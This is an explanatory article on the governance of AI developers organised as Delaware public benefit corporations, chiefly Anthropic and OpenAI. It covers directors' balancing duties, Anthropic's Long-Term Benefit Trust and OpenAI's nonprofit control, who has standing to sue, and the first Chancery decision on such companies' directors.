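# Public benefit corporations and long-term benefit trusts at AI developers

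## What problem are these structures meant to solve?

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh the public's interest alongside their shareholders' profit. Several AI developers are public benefit corporations, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have also given people other than investors power over who sits on the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

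Most people who deal with a company can protect themselves to some degree by bargaining. Customers can refuse to buy, and workers can ask for more pay. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's own account of its design, starts with the general public, which has no contract with an AI developer and so no way to charge for a harm it suffers. Economists call such a harm an externality. The usual example is a factory that switches to a cheaper, dirtier process and keeps all the savings while its smoke spreads over the whole town. Anthropic believes that AI may produce larger externalities than anything before it, including threats to all of humanity, as well as enormous benefits.

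### How an ordinary company works

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware and follow its company law. Founders create a company by filing a charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the charter must state the company's purpose, although "any lawful act or activity" is enough. If the company will have more than one class of shares, the charter must also set out the rights of each class.

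A company can give some shareholders more voting power than their share of its equity. Meta, the owner of Facebook, sells the public Class A shares with one vote each, while insiders hold Class B shares with ten. Mark Zuckerberg therefore has majority control of Meta with 13.6% of its equity, as the Delaware judge Laster noted in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). A charter can even create shares that carry votes but almost no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a class of such shares that gives the Trust its power to elect directors. The three helped design this class as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

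The board of directors runs the company or, more often, supervises the executives who do. Shareholders do not manage the company, but by default only they can elect, remove or sue the directors. Companies often pay directors in shares, which gives the directors another reason to care about the share price.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after other people's property. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if those decisions turned out badly. Directors who do have a conflict may have to prove that the decision was entirely fair. The company's charter can also free directors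 from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. Directors who honestly misjudge a risk are therefore unlikely to be held liable, whether they were too cautious or not cautious enough.

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they are not personally liable for the company's debts unless the charter provides otherwise. If a company injures people and owes them more than it owns, the shareholders lose the value of their shares, and the victims do not receive the rest of what they are owed.

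A common theory holds that this is fair because shareholders are paid only after the company has satisfied everyone else with a legitimate claim. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, calls the theory nonsense. His counterexamples include many products sold for profit, such as tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline. Shareholders often make back more than they invested from companies that never repair the damage, and nobody asks them to return the gains.

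### What Delaware law asks of directors

Two decisions of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company-law disputes, define what directors of an ordinary company may do for the public.

One case concerned craigslist, the classified-ads site. It had about 34 employees and charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the shares and dominated the board. In 2004 the auction company eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist in a deal that paid each of them $8 million. In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with measures against eBay, including a "rights plan" that restricted it from buying more shares and made it hard to sell its stake in one block. They defended the plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths from owners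 who would try to make more money from the site.

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) struck down the plan. He accepted that the two men sincerely thought craigslist should not exist to maximize shareholders' wealth, and he wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities. But they had chosen a for-profit company and taken an outside investor's money, and he ruled that their duties included, at a minimum, promoting the company's value for its shareholders.

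eBay challenged craigslist's defensive measures, not its free ads. Chandler applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule because Delaware courts look more closely at directors' defenses against a possible change of control. Under the business judgment rule, he explained, a court will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually serve shareholders. Craigslist's directors got into trouble because they openly rejected the aim of serving shareholders.

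The other case tested whether shareholders could force a board to be *more* careful of the public. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, alleged that Meta's directors had put profit ahead of users' safety. His complaint drew on press reports of internal documents, including a finding that Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's Class A shares, and such investors hold shares across nearly the whole market. Their returns depend on the whole economy, so they lose when one company profits by damaging the rest. McRitchie argued that directors who owe duties to such shareholders must therefore avoid that damage.

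Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company, and must seek its long-term value regardless of the effect on the shareholders' other investments. He called externalities "a serious concern" but thought company law a "poor vehicle" for dealing with them. Companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could reincorporate in another state. McRitchie's rule also would not reliably help the public. Laster cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with stakes in every competitor gains when they all cut output and raise prices.

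### How much room this leaves for caution

Laster wrote that directors can and should consider a decision's effects on workers, the economy and society, because a company that becomes a pariah will not create lasting value for its owners. But they must treat those effects as a means to that value, not as a separate goal. They also may not knowingly break the law for profit, even when the fine is smaller than the gain. Founders who want their directors to have different duties can write them into the charter. Laster gave Delaware's public benefit corporation statute as an example of the kind of change the law allows.

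*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, agrees that no court will compel a board to reduce externalities. But it argues that Laster's language is too narrow, and that a board may choose to avoid harming outsiders and rely on the business judgment rule to protect that choice. Boards already accommodate diversified investors by taking bigger risks and paying out more cash than would suit an owner whose wealth was all in one firm, and nobody thinks this breaches a duty. On this view, the real limit on boards is the shareholders' power to vote directors out.

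The disagreement is mostly about which reasons directors may give. It would seldom decide a case, because a well-advised board will always cite long-term value. Directors do lose their discretion in one situation, when a company is up for sale to the highest bidder. They must then get the best price for shareholders and may not weigh anyone else's interests. The Delaware Supreme Court established this rule in 1986, in a case about the takeover of the cosmetics company Revlon.

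### A release that pays shareholders and costs everyone else

An example shows where the ordinary rules fall short. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion has a new model ready. Releasing it would add $5 billion to the company's value, but would also carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of harm to outsiders.

| | Release goes well (999 in 1,000) | Catastrophe (1 in 1,000) | Expected result |
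|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | gain $5 billion | lose $1 trillion | gain of about $4 billion |
| Outsiders | no change | lose $10 trillion | loss of $10 billion |
| Society as a whole | gain $5 billion | lose $11 trillion | loss of about $6 billion |

The last column weights each outcome by its probability. Shareholders have a 999 in 1,000 chance of gaining $5 billion, which is worth just under $5 billion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, which subtracts $1 billion, so their expected gain is about $4 billion. Outsiders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. The owners therefore have a financial reason to make the decision, even though the expected loss to society as a whole, including them, is about $6 billion.

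The two sums differ because of limited liability. If shareholders had to pay for the whole catastrophe themselves, and could, they would face the same expected loss of $6 billion as everyone else and would want the model kept back. But they can lose no more than the $1 trillion their shares were worth. A lawsuit by the victims would not change this, because the company would have nothing left to pay them. Even if its full $1 trillion survived, it would cover only a tenth of the harm.

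With these stakes, shareholders expect to gain from the release as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 200, but society expects to gain only if it is below about 1 in 2,200. If the risk is between those figures, a board that forecasts it accurately and is perfectly loyal to shareholders will still make the wrong decision for the public.

The example may exaggerate the conflict between shareholders and the public in two ways. First, it gives outsiders no benefit when the release goes well, whereas a useful model helps its customers and may speed up research that helps everyone. If those benefits came to a little over $6 billion, society would break even. Second, it treats shareholders and outsiders as separate people. McRitchie argued that they overlap, and the shareholders' expected gain would disappear if about two-fifths of the outside harm fell on their other investments.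 Under Delaware's rule, however, directors are supposed to ignore those other investments.

An ordinary board could decide to wait and would probably be safe in court. Nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented disaster with any precision, and directors who honestly put the risk at 1 in 100 would conclude that shareholders stood to lose about $5 billion, which is a conventional business reason to wait. The directors would be on weaker ground if they accepted the 1 in 1,000 estimate and wrote in the minutes that they were giving up $4 billion of their shareholders' money for the sake of strangers, because that reasoning would resemble the craigslist directors'.

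But a board that goes ahead with a release needs no excuse, and that seems the bigger problem. Strine describes large institutional investors who press managers to deliver immediate returns or be replaced, and a market that strongly rewards AI developers for being first. The rule against breaking the law for profit helps only where a law forbids the release, and Anthropic gave the slow pace of lawmaking as a reason for building safeguards into its own governance. Strine and Laster would both look first to outside regulation. Strine would even make companies strictly liable, at least initially, when their AI harms others, and have individual investors pay if the company cannot.

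### Permitting, choosing and compelling

A company's governance structure could change the decision about the release by permitting directors to refuse, putting directors on the board who would refuse, or letting someone compel the directors to refuse.

Legal permission to forgo profit helps a board that already wants to hold the model back, but it doesn't restrain one that would rather have the $4 billion. The business judgment rule already gives directors most of this freedom, so the main gain is that the board can record its real reason for holding the model back.

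Choosing the directors influences what the board wants, and it works before the release and without a lawsuit. The outcome then depends on who chooses them and how good their judgment is. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn that the people who choose directors may do too little for the mission, or so much that they harm both the investors and the mission itself.

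Compulsion is the only one of the three that works on an unwilling board. It requires someone with the legal right to step in, enough information to know when, and enough time to act. Timing is particularly difficult with AI because a suit for damages after a catastrophe cannot prevent it. Prevention requires a power that can stop the release beforehand, such as a veto or a court order.

The law on public benefit corporations mainly permits directors to serve the public's interests rather than compelling them to. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* tells directors to balance those interests against shareholders' profit, but it gives outsiders no right to sue if they fail to. Anthropic said it added its Trust because its legal form allowed directors to weigh the public's interests but did not make them answer to anyone for doing so. The Trust and the OpenAI Foundation work by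 choosing directors, and one of the Foundation's committees can also block company actions that bear on safety.

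## What does Delaware law require of a public benefit corporation's directors?

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law set the rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 361 makes a PBC subject to the same law as any other Delaware corporation, except where the other sections differ. By default, its shareholders still elect the board, receive any dividends and have limited liability. PBC status brings no tax exemption, because a PBC is a business and not a charity.

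A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit for the company to promote. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on some group of people, communities or interests, other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects, so almost any honest business could name one that qualifies. No state official decides whether the benefit is important or the company is likely to achieve it. The company must also identify itself as a PBC in its charter, on any share certificates and in notices of shareholder meetings.

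### The balancing duty

The central rule, in section 365, is that the board must run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the public benefit in the charter. *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier*, a client note from the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as examples of the people affected. If an AI developer's models could cause a catastrophe, this group may include everyone.

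Section 365 does not define "balance", and it neither weights nor ranks the interests that directors must balance. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), an article on OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Delaware's courts had not settled the matter by August 2026.

Companies and their lawyers describe this duty differently. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, Anthropic tells investors that it is "required to balance" the interests. Morley and colleagues, its outside lawyers, wrote that the corporate form "allows" directors to pursue them together. Both are right, because directors must balance the interests but have wide discretion over how. OpenAI's *Our structure* goes further, describing the form as "ensuring the company's mission and commercial success advance together". Section 365 cannot ensure this, and directors would have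 nothing to balance if the two always advanced together.

Under subsection (b), directors who make these decisions satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To meet that last condition, directors need only show that a sensible person could have agreed with them, even if most would not have. The test resembles the business judgment rule, but it also covers decisions that openly cost shareholders money to benefit others.

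Subsection (b) also rules out any duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Directors must consider those people's interests, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

Under subsection (c), owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless the same holding would create one at an ordinary company. In the earlier example of a risky release, a director with 1% of the developer's shares would gain $50 million if the release went well, but could still vote on it as a disinterested director.

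Subsection (c) also makes it unlikely that directors without a conflict of interest will have to pay damages for balancing the interests badly. A charter can already excuse directors from damages for carelessness, and under the subsection, a failure to balance the interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors have no conflict, unless the charter says it does.

### Reports to shareholders, and the "B Corp" certificate

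Section 366 requires the board to give shareholders a statement on the public benefit at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and its own assessment of how well the company has done.

Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can become "greenwashing" because boards have so much leeway over what they do and how they report it. AI developers may find honest measurement especially hard, according to Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University. In an Associated Press article by Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she said that people in Silicon Valley who are already convinced that their work is good for humanity might not ask the right questions about how to measure its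 benefit.

Delaware does not require the statement to be public, though a charter can require public or more frequent statements, or certification by an outside body. Many other states are stricter. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) lists outside evaluations, special benefit directors or officers, and annual public reports among their requirements. OpenAI has agreed to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress toward its mission. This is a term of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's conditions for not opposing OpenAI's change into a PBC.

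A "B Corp" is a company certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance. People often confuse B Corps with PBCs, but a company can be a PBC without ever applying for certification. If B Lab withdraws a company's certification, the directors' legal duties stay the same, because those duties come from the company's charter and state law.

### How Delaware made the status easier to adopt and to drop

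The Delaware General Assembly created the PBC with *Senate Bill No. 47*, which took effect on August 1, 2013. An existing company could become a PBC only if the holders of 90% of each class of its shares agreed, including nonvoting classes. Shareholders who had not agreed received appraisal rights, so they could ask the Court of Chancery to set a fair value for their shares and make the company buy them out.

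The Delaware General Assembly relaxed the rules in 2015 with *Senate Bill 75* and again in 2020 with *House Bill No. 341*.

| Rules in force from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class, including nonvoting shares | two-thirds of each class, including nonvoting shares |
| August 2015 | two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote | two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote |
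| July 2020 | a majority of the outstanding voting shares | a majority of the outstanding voting shares |

Companies can also gain or lose the status by merging, and the same voting requirements applied to those mergers. *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) summarizes the latest change.

The 2015 act also removed appraisal rights in most conversions of companies with listed shares or more than 2,000 shareholders, and the 2020 act repealed the special appraisal rights altogether. According to JD Supra's *2020 Delaware General Corporation Law*, these rights may have deterred some conversions because a company might have had to buy out every objecting shareholder in cash. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, became a PBC in 2021.

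Giving up public benefit status also became easier, and a few companies have since done so. For a company with a structure like Anthropic's, the loss of separate class votes probably matters more than the lower voting thresholds. Under the 2013 rules, the holders of just over a third of any one class could stop the company from giving up its public benefit. A trust that held a whole class of shares would have had a veto automatically, however few shares the class contained. Today such a trust has a veto only if the company's documents grant one.

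Founders can make the public benefit harder to drop, because Delaware law lets a charter require a larger vote for any corporate action. OpenAI must get its nonprofit's written approval before changing the part of its charter that states the mission. The ordinary rule for charter amendments also offers some protection. The board must propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, so shareholders who want to drop the public benefit against the directors' wishes must first replace the directors.

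The 2020 act also protected directors by default: if a director has no conflict of interest, failing to meet the balancing requirement does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says it does. Before 2020, directors had this protection only if the charter included a clause granting it.

Delaware reformed its corporation law again in 2025 and 2026, but as of August 2026 the history notes in the Delaware Code listed no amendment to sections 361 to 368 after 2020. Reforms to the general law can still affect PBCs through section 361. The 2025 reform, for example, made it easier for companies to protect deals with controlling shareholders from legal challenge and narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records.

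### The purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI

Because the balancing duty is so loose, the wording of the public benefit is one of the few ways founders can guide later directors. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared versions of Anthropic's charter that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. In 2021 the company's purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic described the same purpose to investors in 2026.

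OpenAI's PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The two purposes sound alike but would support different arguments in board discussions.

Anthropic's purpose is an activity, developing AI responsibly. The word "responsibly" gives its directors a good reason to delay a model or hold it back. But if they stopped developing AI altogether, they would struggle to argue that they were still promoting that purpose, and would have to rely on the interests of the people affected to justify the decision.

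OpenAI's purpose is an outcome, which the company can pursue without building anything itself. If another developer were closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of work) and was doing it safely, OpenAI could serve its purpose by helping. In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, the company promises to stop competing and start assisting in roughly that situation. Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had opposed the company's plans, welcomed the attorneys general's insistence that the PBC adopt these principles in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group also pointed out that the promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

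"Advanced AI" clearly covers the models that Anthropic sells today. "Artificial general intelligence" is a narrower term with a disputed meaning, so OpenAI's directors have to decide how a product that may not be AGI relates to the company's stated purpose. A narrow reading of the term could leave much of OpenAI's ordinary business outside that purpose.

The phrase "long-term" allows Anthropic's directors to accept drawbacks now for later benefits. That could justify either withholding a profitable model or releasing a somewhat risky one to pay for future safety research. OpenAI's word "all" raises the question of who benefits. A technology that made most people richer and a minority much poorer might be for the "benefit of humanity" on the whole, but it would be harder to say that it benefited all of humanity.

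Neither purpose includes a maximum acceptable risk or a way to measure benefit. Directors acting in good faith could cite either one to support opposite decisions.

OpenAI's charter adds a stricter rule for safety and security decisions. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, directors making these decisions must consider only the mission, not shareholders' finances or anyone else's interests. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, for example, they must disregard the shareholders' financial interests that directors of an ordinary PBC would have to consider. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also negotiated with OpenAI and wanted its safety mission to have "primacy", as Delaware News (2025) reported.

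OpenAI's directors apply the ordinary balance to everything else. Not For Private Gain criticized the stricter rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The rule's scope depends heavily on what counts as "safety and security", and OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). It is also unclear how a court would reconcile the rule with section 365, which requires every PBC's board to balance all of the interests. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), a general provision that lets a charter vary the board's powers.

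### What a board may decide about the risky release

In the earlier example, a release would give shareholders an expected gain of about $4 billion and outsiders an expected loss of $10 billion. Anthropic uses the decision to deploy an AI system as an example of what its PBC status helps with.

Suppose the board refuses the release, and its minutes record that the directors accepted both estimates and gave up the $4 billion because the likely harm to other people was greater. An ordinary corporation's board would run a legal risk by writing this down. Section 365 would protect a PBC's board, provided the directors had studied the evidence and had no conflict of interest.

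Now suppose the board accepts the same estimates and approves the release. The minutes record that the model will help customers and speed up medical research, that the revenue will pay for safety work, and that rivals will probably release something similar within months. The directors considered the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and accepted it. Some sensible people would agree, so this decision is very likely lawful too.

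Section 365 doesn't specify how heavily directors must count other people's losses, which leaves them some freedom in deciding on the release. If they value a dollar of harm to outsiders at 40 cents of shareholders' money, the expected gain and loss are about equal. They will favor the release if they use a lower figure and oppose it if they use a higher one.

Directors' discretion has limits. Directors who refused to look at the company's safety tests would not be informed. A director secretly paid by a customer waiting for the model would have a conflict of interest. A board that recorded that it gave the public's interests no weight would fail to balance, the opposite of the craigslist directors' mistake.

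The test of "ordinary, sound judgment" might prevent a release if the risk were several times higher. At 1 in 250, the shareholders' expected gain would fall to about $1 billion, while the expected loss to outsiders would rise to $40 billion. Few, if any, sensible people who accepted both numbers would approve the release. Directors could much more easily defend it by disputing the numbers.

Under OpenAI's special rule, its directors could not consider the $4 billion at all if the release counted as a safety issue. They could approve the release only if they believed that the model's benefits to humanity were worth more than the expected $10 billion of harm.

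Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June 2026, suggested that Anthropic's PBC status could cause some investors to discount its stock. Section 365 would rarely force Anthropic's directors to give up a profitable release, so those investors would mostly be guessing what the directors will choose to do.

### Selling the company

PBC status matters most when a company is being sold, because an ordinary board can be required to accept the best price for shareholders.

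Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the problem for Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was "the wrong guy to police the public square", they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed their doubts about Musk against the price.

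A Delaware board can usually decide that a company is not for sale, and can turn down a high offer if it believes in good faith that shareholders will do better by keeping their shares, so Gadinis slightly overstates the ordinary rule. Twitter's directors would have found it hard to argue this if their own advisers thought the shares were worth far less than Musk was offering. They could not have rejected his offer on the grounds that Twitter's users would be better off under a different owner, unless they could also show how this would help shareholders.

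Suppose an AI developer has decided to sell itself for cash and receives two bids. One buyer offers $1.2 trillion and plans to close the safety team, while the other offers $1 trillion and would keep it. The directors of an ordinary company would have to take the higher bid. Under section 365, a PBC's directors could openly accept $200 billion less for their shareholders because they thought the public would be safer. They could also take the higher bid, since the balancing duty does not require them to put safety first.

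Shareholders normally have to approve a merger, and many would vote against one that paid them $200 billion less than a rival offer. A PBC's directors can therefore keep out a buyer they distrust more easily than they can sell the company to one they prefer.

Even the power to reject a takeover bid is somewhat uncertain. A rejected bidder can offer to buy shares directly from shareholders, and the board might need a defense like craigslist's rights plan to stop it. A PBC's directors could defend such a plan by citing the public purpose in the company's charter, which craigslist's charter lacked. But Delaware courts look closely at takeover defenses and have not yet defined what the balancing duty requires.

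The sale may also end the directors' protection of the public benefit. A buyer that acquires all the shares can normally replace the board and then vote to remove the public benefit from the charter. A sale of OpenAI requires written approval from its nonprofit. At a PBC without such a veto, directors who want to protect the mission would have to get promises from the buyer before the sale and give someone the right to enforce those promises afterward.

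## Who can enforce the duty to the public, and how often is it enforced?

Only shareholders who own enough shares can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for failing to balance the three interests. Delaware created the form in 2013, but its Court of Chancery did not rule on PBC directors' duties until July 2026. The shareholders in that case sued to get a better deal for themselves, and they lost.

### Who may sue

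A court will hear a lawsuit only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. When directors breach their duties, the claim usually belongs to the company. The board decides whether the company sues, and directors seldom vote to sue themselves. Delaware therefore lets shareholders bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, or convince the court that asking would be pointless because at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially.

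Section 367 also requires plaintiffs suing over the balancing duty to together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Under the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), shareholders who met the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", so smaller shareholders could argue that they were free to sue in other ways. Legislators amended the Code in 2020, and the threshold now applies to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

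People harmed by the company cannot use section 367 unless they also own enough of its shares. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a town's water supply. The residents could sue the developer for negligence, as they could any company, but they could not sue its directors for giving too little weight to public safety.

The threshold applies only to suits about balancing. A holder of a single share could still sue directors for taking a bribe, or for making no effort to check whether the company was obeying safety laws, because those are breaches of duty at any Delaware company. Where a safety law exists, a suit over the failure to check compliance may protect the public better than one about balancing.

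### The threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing made a balancing suit far easier to bring. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports a $1.5 trillion valuation. At the offer price of $83, that implies about 18 billion shares, perhaps because the valuation includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. At the same price, 2% of 17 billion shares is worth about $28 billion.

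Anthropic (2026) announced that its Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so the $2 million threshold now applies. At $83 a share, a plaintiff needs 24,097 shares, or about one in every 700,000. Listing cut the required stake by a factor of about 14,000. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify.

| Shareholder | Holding | Could sue alone under the 2% rule? | Could sue alone under the $2 million rule? |
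|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 13.4% | Yes | Yes |
| One of the seven co-founders | about 1.4% | No | Yes |
| An investor with 24,097 Class A shares | about 0.00014% | No | Yes |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | one Class T share | No | No |

The percentages for Amazon and Google come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both companies hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on ordinary matters, but the right to sue under section 367 depends only on how many shares a plaintiff owns.

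The Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but it could not bring a balancing suit by itself because its single share carries no claim on profits. Trustees who thought directors were neglecting the public would have to replace those directors or hope another shareholder sued.

A derivative plaintiff must also have owned shares when the directors made the challenged decision, and must keep them while the suit continues. An advocacy group therefore cannot buy shares after a dangerous release and then sue over it.

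### Who would want to sue

In the earlier example, releasing a risky model gives the shareholders of a $1 trillion company an expected gain of about $4 billion, or 0.4%. An investor with $2 million of shares can expect to gain $8,000. If that investor sued and stopped the release, they would give up the expected $8,000 and have to pay legal fees. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages would also have little reason to take the case, because directors without a conflict of interest are unlikely to owe damages.

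A shareholder who cares about the public might still sue, because for $8,000 and the legal costs, a successful suit would spare outsiders an expected loss of $10 billion. A charitable foundation or a group of worried employees with shares might accept that trade. Diversified investors like those in McRitchie's case against Meta could even gain financially if enough of the harm would otherwise fall on other companies they own.

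Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, are less likely to sue because they are also its business partners, and a lawsuit would put those relationships at risk. Google also sells competing models, so a court might suspect its motives if it sued to have one of Anthropic's models held back.

Investors can also use section 367 to argue that a board has been too generous to the public.

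### The first decision on PBC directors' duties

The 2026 case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to students. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reports that in early 2025 MPower was running short of cash and was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep a minimum balance. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its shares offered to lend it roughly $28 million. In return, they would appoint a majority of the board and gain the right to convert MPower's debts to them into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%.

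Two of MPower's directors represented one of the funds and did not vote. A committee of three other directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Other shareholders, whose combined stake could shrink from 74.5% to 15%, sued the committee and the funds.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors who sell control do not have to seek the best price for shareholders, because such a requirement would contradict their duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. The ruling supports the view that a PBC's board may accept a lower bid from a buyer it considers safer.

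Cook left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions. If they did, they might ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a "range of reasonableness", a stricter test than the business judgment rule. He did not need to settle the question because the plaintiffs had not overcome section 365(b)'s protection for informed and disinterested directors.

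The plaintiffs accepted that the committee had no conflict of interest, but argued that it was uninformed because it should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook ruled that this was not enough, because it concerned only the shareholders' financial interests. According to Sidley, plaintiffs must allege facts showing that directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Taken literally, that requirement would also defeat a shareholder who could prove only that a board had ignored the public. But the investors in Cook's case had complained only about price, so a court might not extend his reasoning that far.

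He also interpreted the section's test of "ordinary, sound judgment" as ruling out only waste, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing in return. The committee met that test easily because MPower got money it badly needed.

The waste test would protect directors who approved the risky release even more than the words of the statute suggest. Few sensible people would approve the release at a 1 in 250 chance of catastrophe, but it would probably not count as waste, because the company would get a valuable product. A plaintiff would have a better chance by showing that the directors never looked at the safety tests. Another judge might hesitate to apply a test designed for bad bargains to a decision that could kill people, and the Delaware Supreme Court could reject Cook's reading.

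*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, concludes that boards acting rationally and without conflicts should have "significant protection and flexibility". All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advised Anthropic on its listing, and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Trust. But the law firm Sidley also calls section 365(b) "a powerful tool" for directors, and the court's decision supports both firms' views.

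Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen public benefit corporations that are listed or soon to be listed, so one decision is a thin record. The decision also leaves the hardest question unanswered, because nobody in the case argued that MPower's directors had harmed students or the wider public.

### What a court could order

Directors' protection from damages may stop a derivative suit before it starts. Shareholders who sue without first asking the board to do so often argue that the directors could not be impartial because they might have to pay damages themselves. Directors who face no such risk can consider a request to sue, and will probably refuse it.

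An injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action, would be more useful to the public. A judge could suspend a release until the board had properly studied the safety evidence. The judge would be less likely to decide how much weight each interest deserves, because section 365 leaves that to the directors. If the board still chose to go ahead after studying the evidence, it would probably be free to do so.

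The plaintiffs would also need to know about the release in time, and shareholders of an AI developer often learn of a new model on the day it comes out. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could still obey an order to switch it off, but an injunction would come too late if the developer had published the model for anyone to download.

### Public officials and other outsiders

Sections 361 to 368 give no state official a role in enforcing the balancing duty. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could set conditions for OpenAI because they oversee charities and a charity controls OpenAI, but most PBCs have no controlling charity.

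Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter for abusing its corporate powers. Courts have reserved that penalty for serious and sustained wrongdoing, so a board that had merely balanced interests poorly would be in little danger. A state pension fund that owned enough shares could sue over the board's balancing, but it would do so as an investor.

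Officials can also enforce laws that apply to all businesses. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets the state's attorney general sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue too if they have lost money or property because of those practices.

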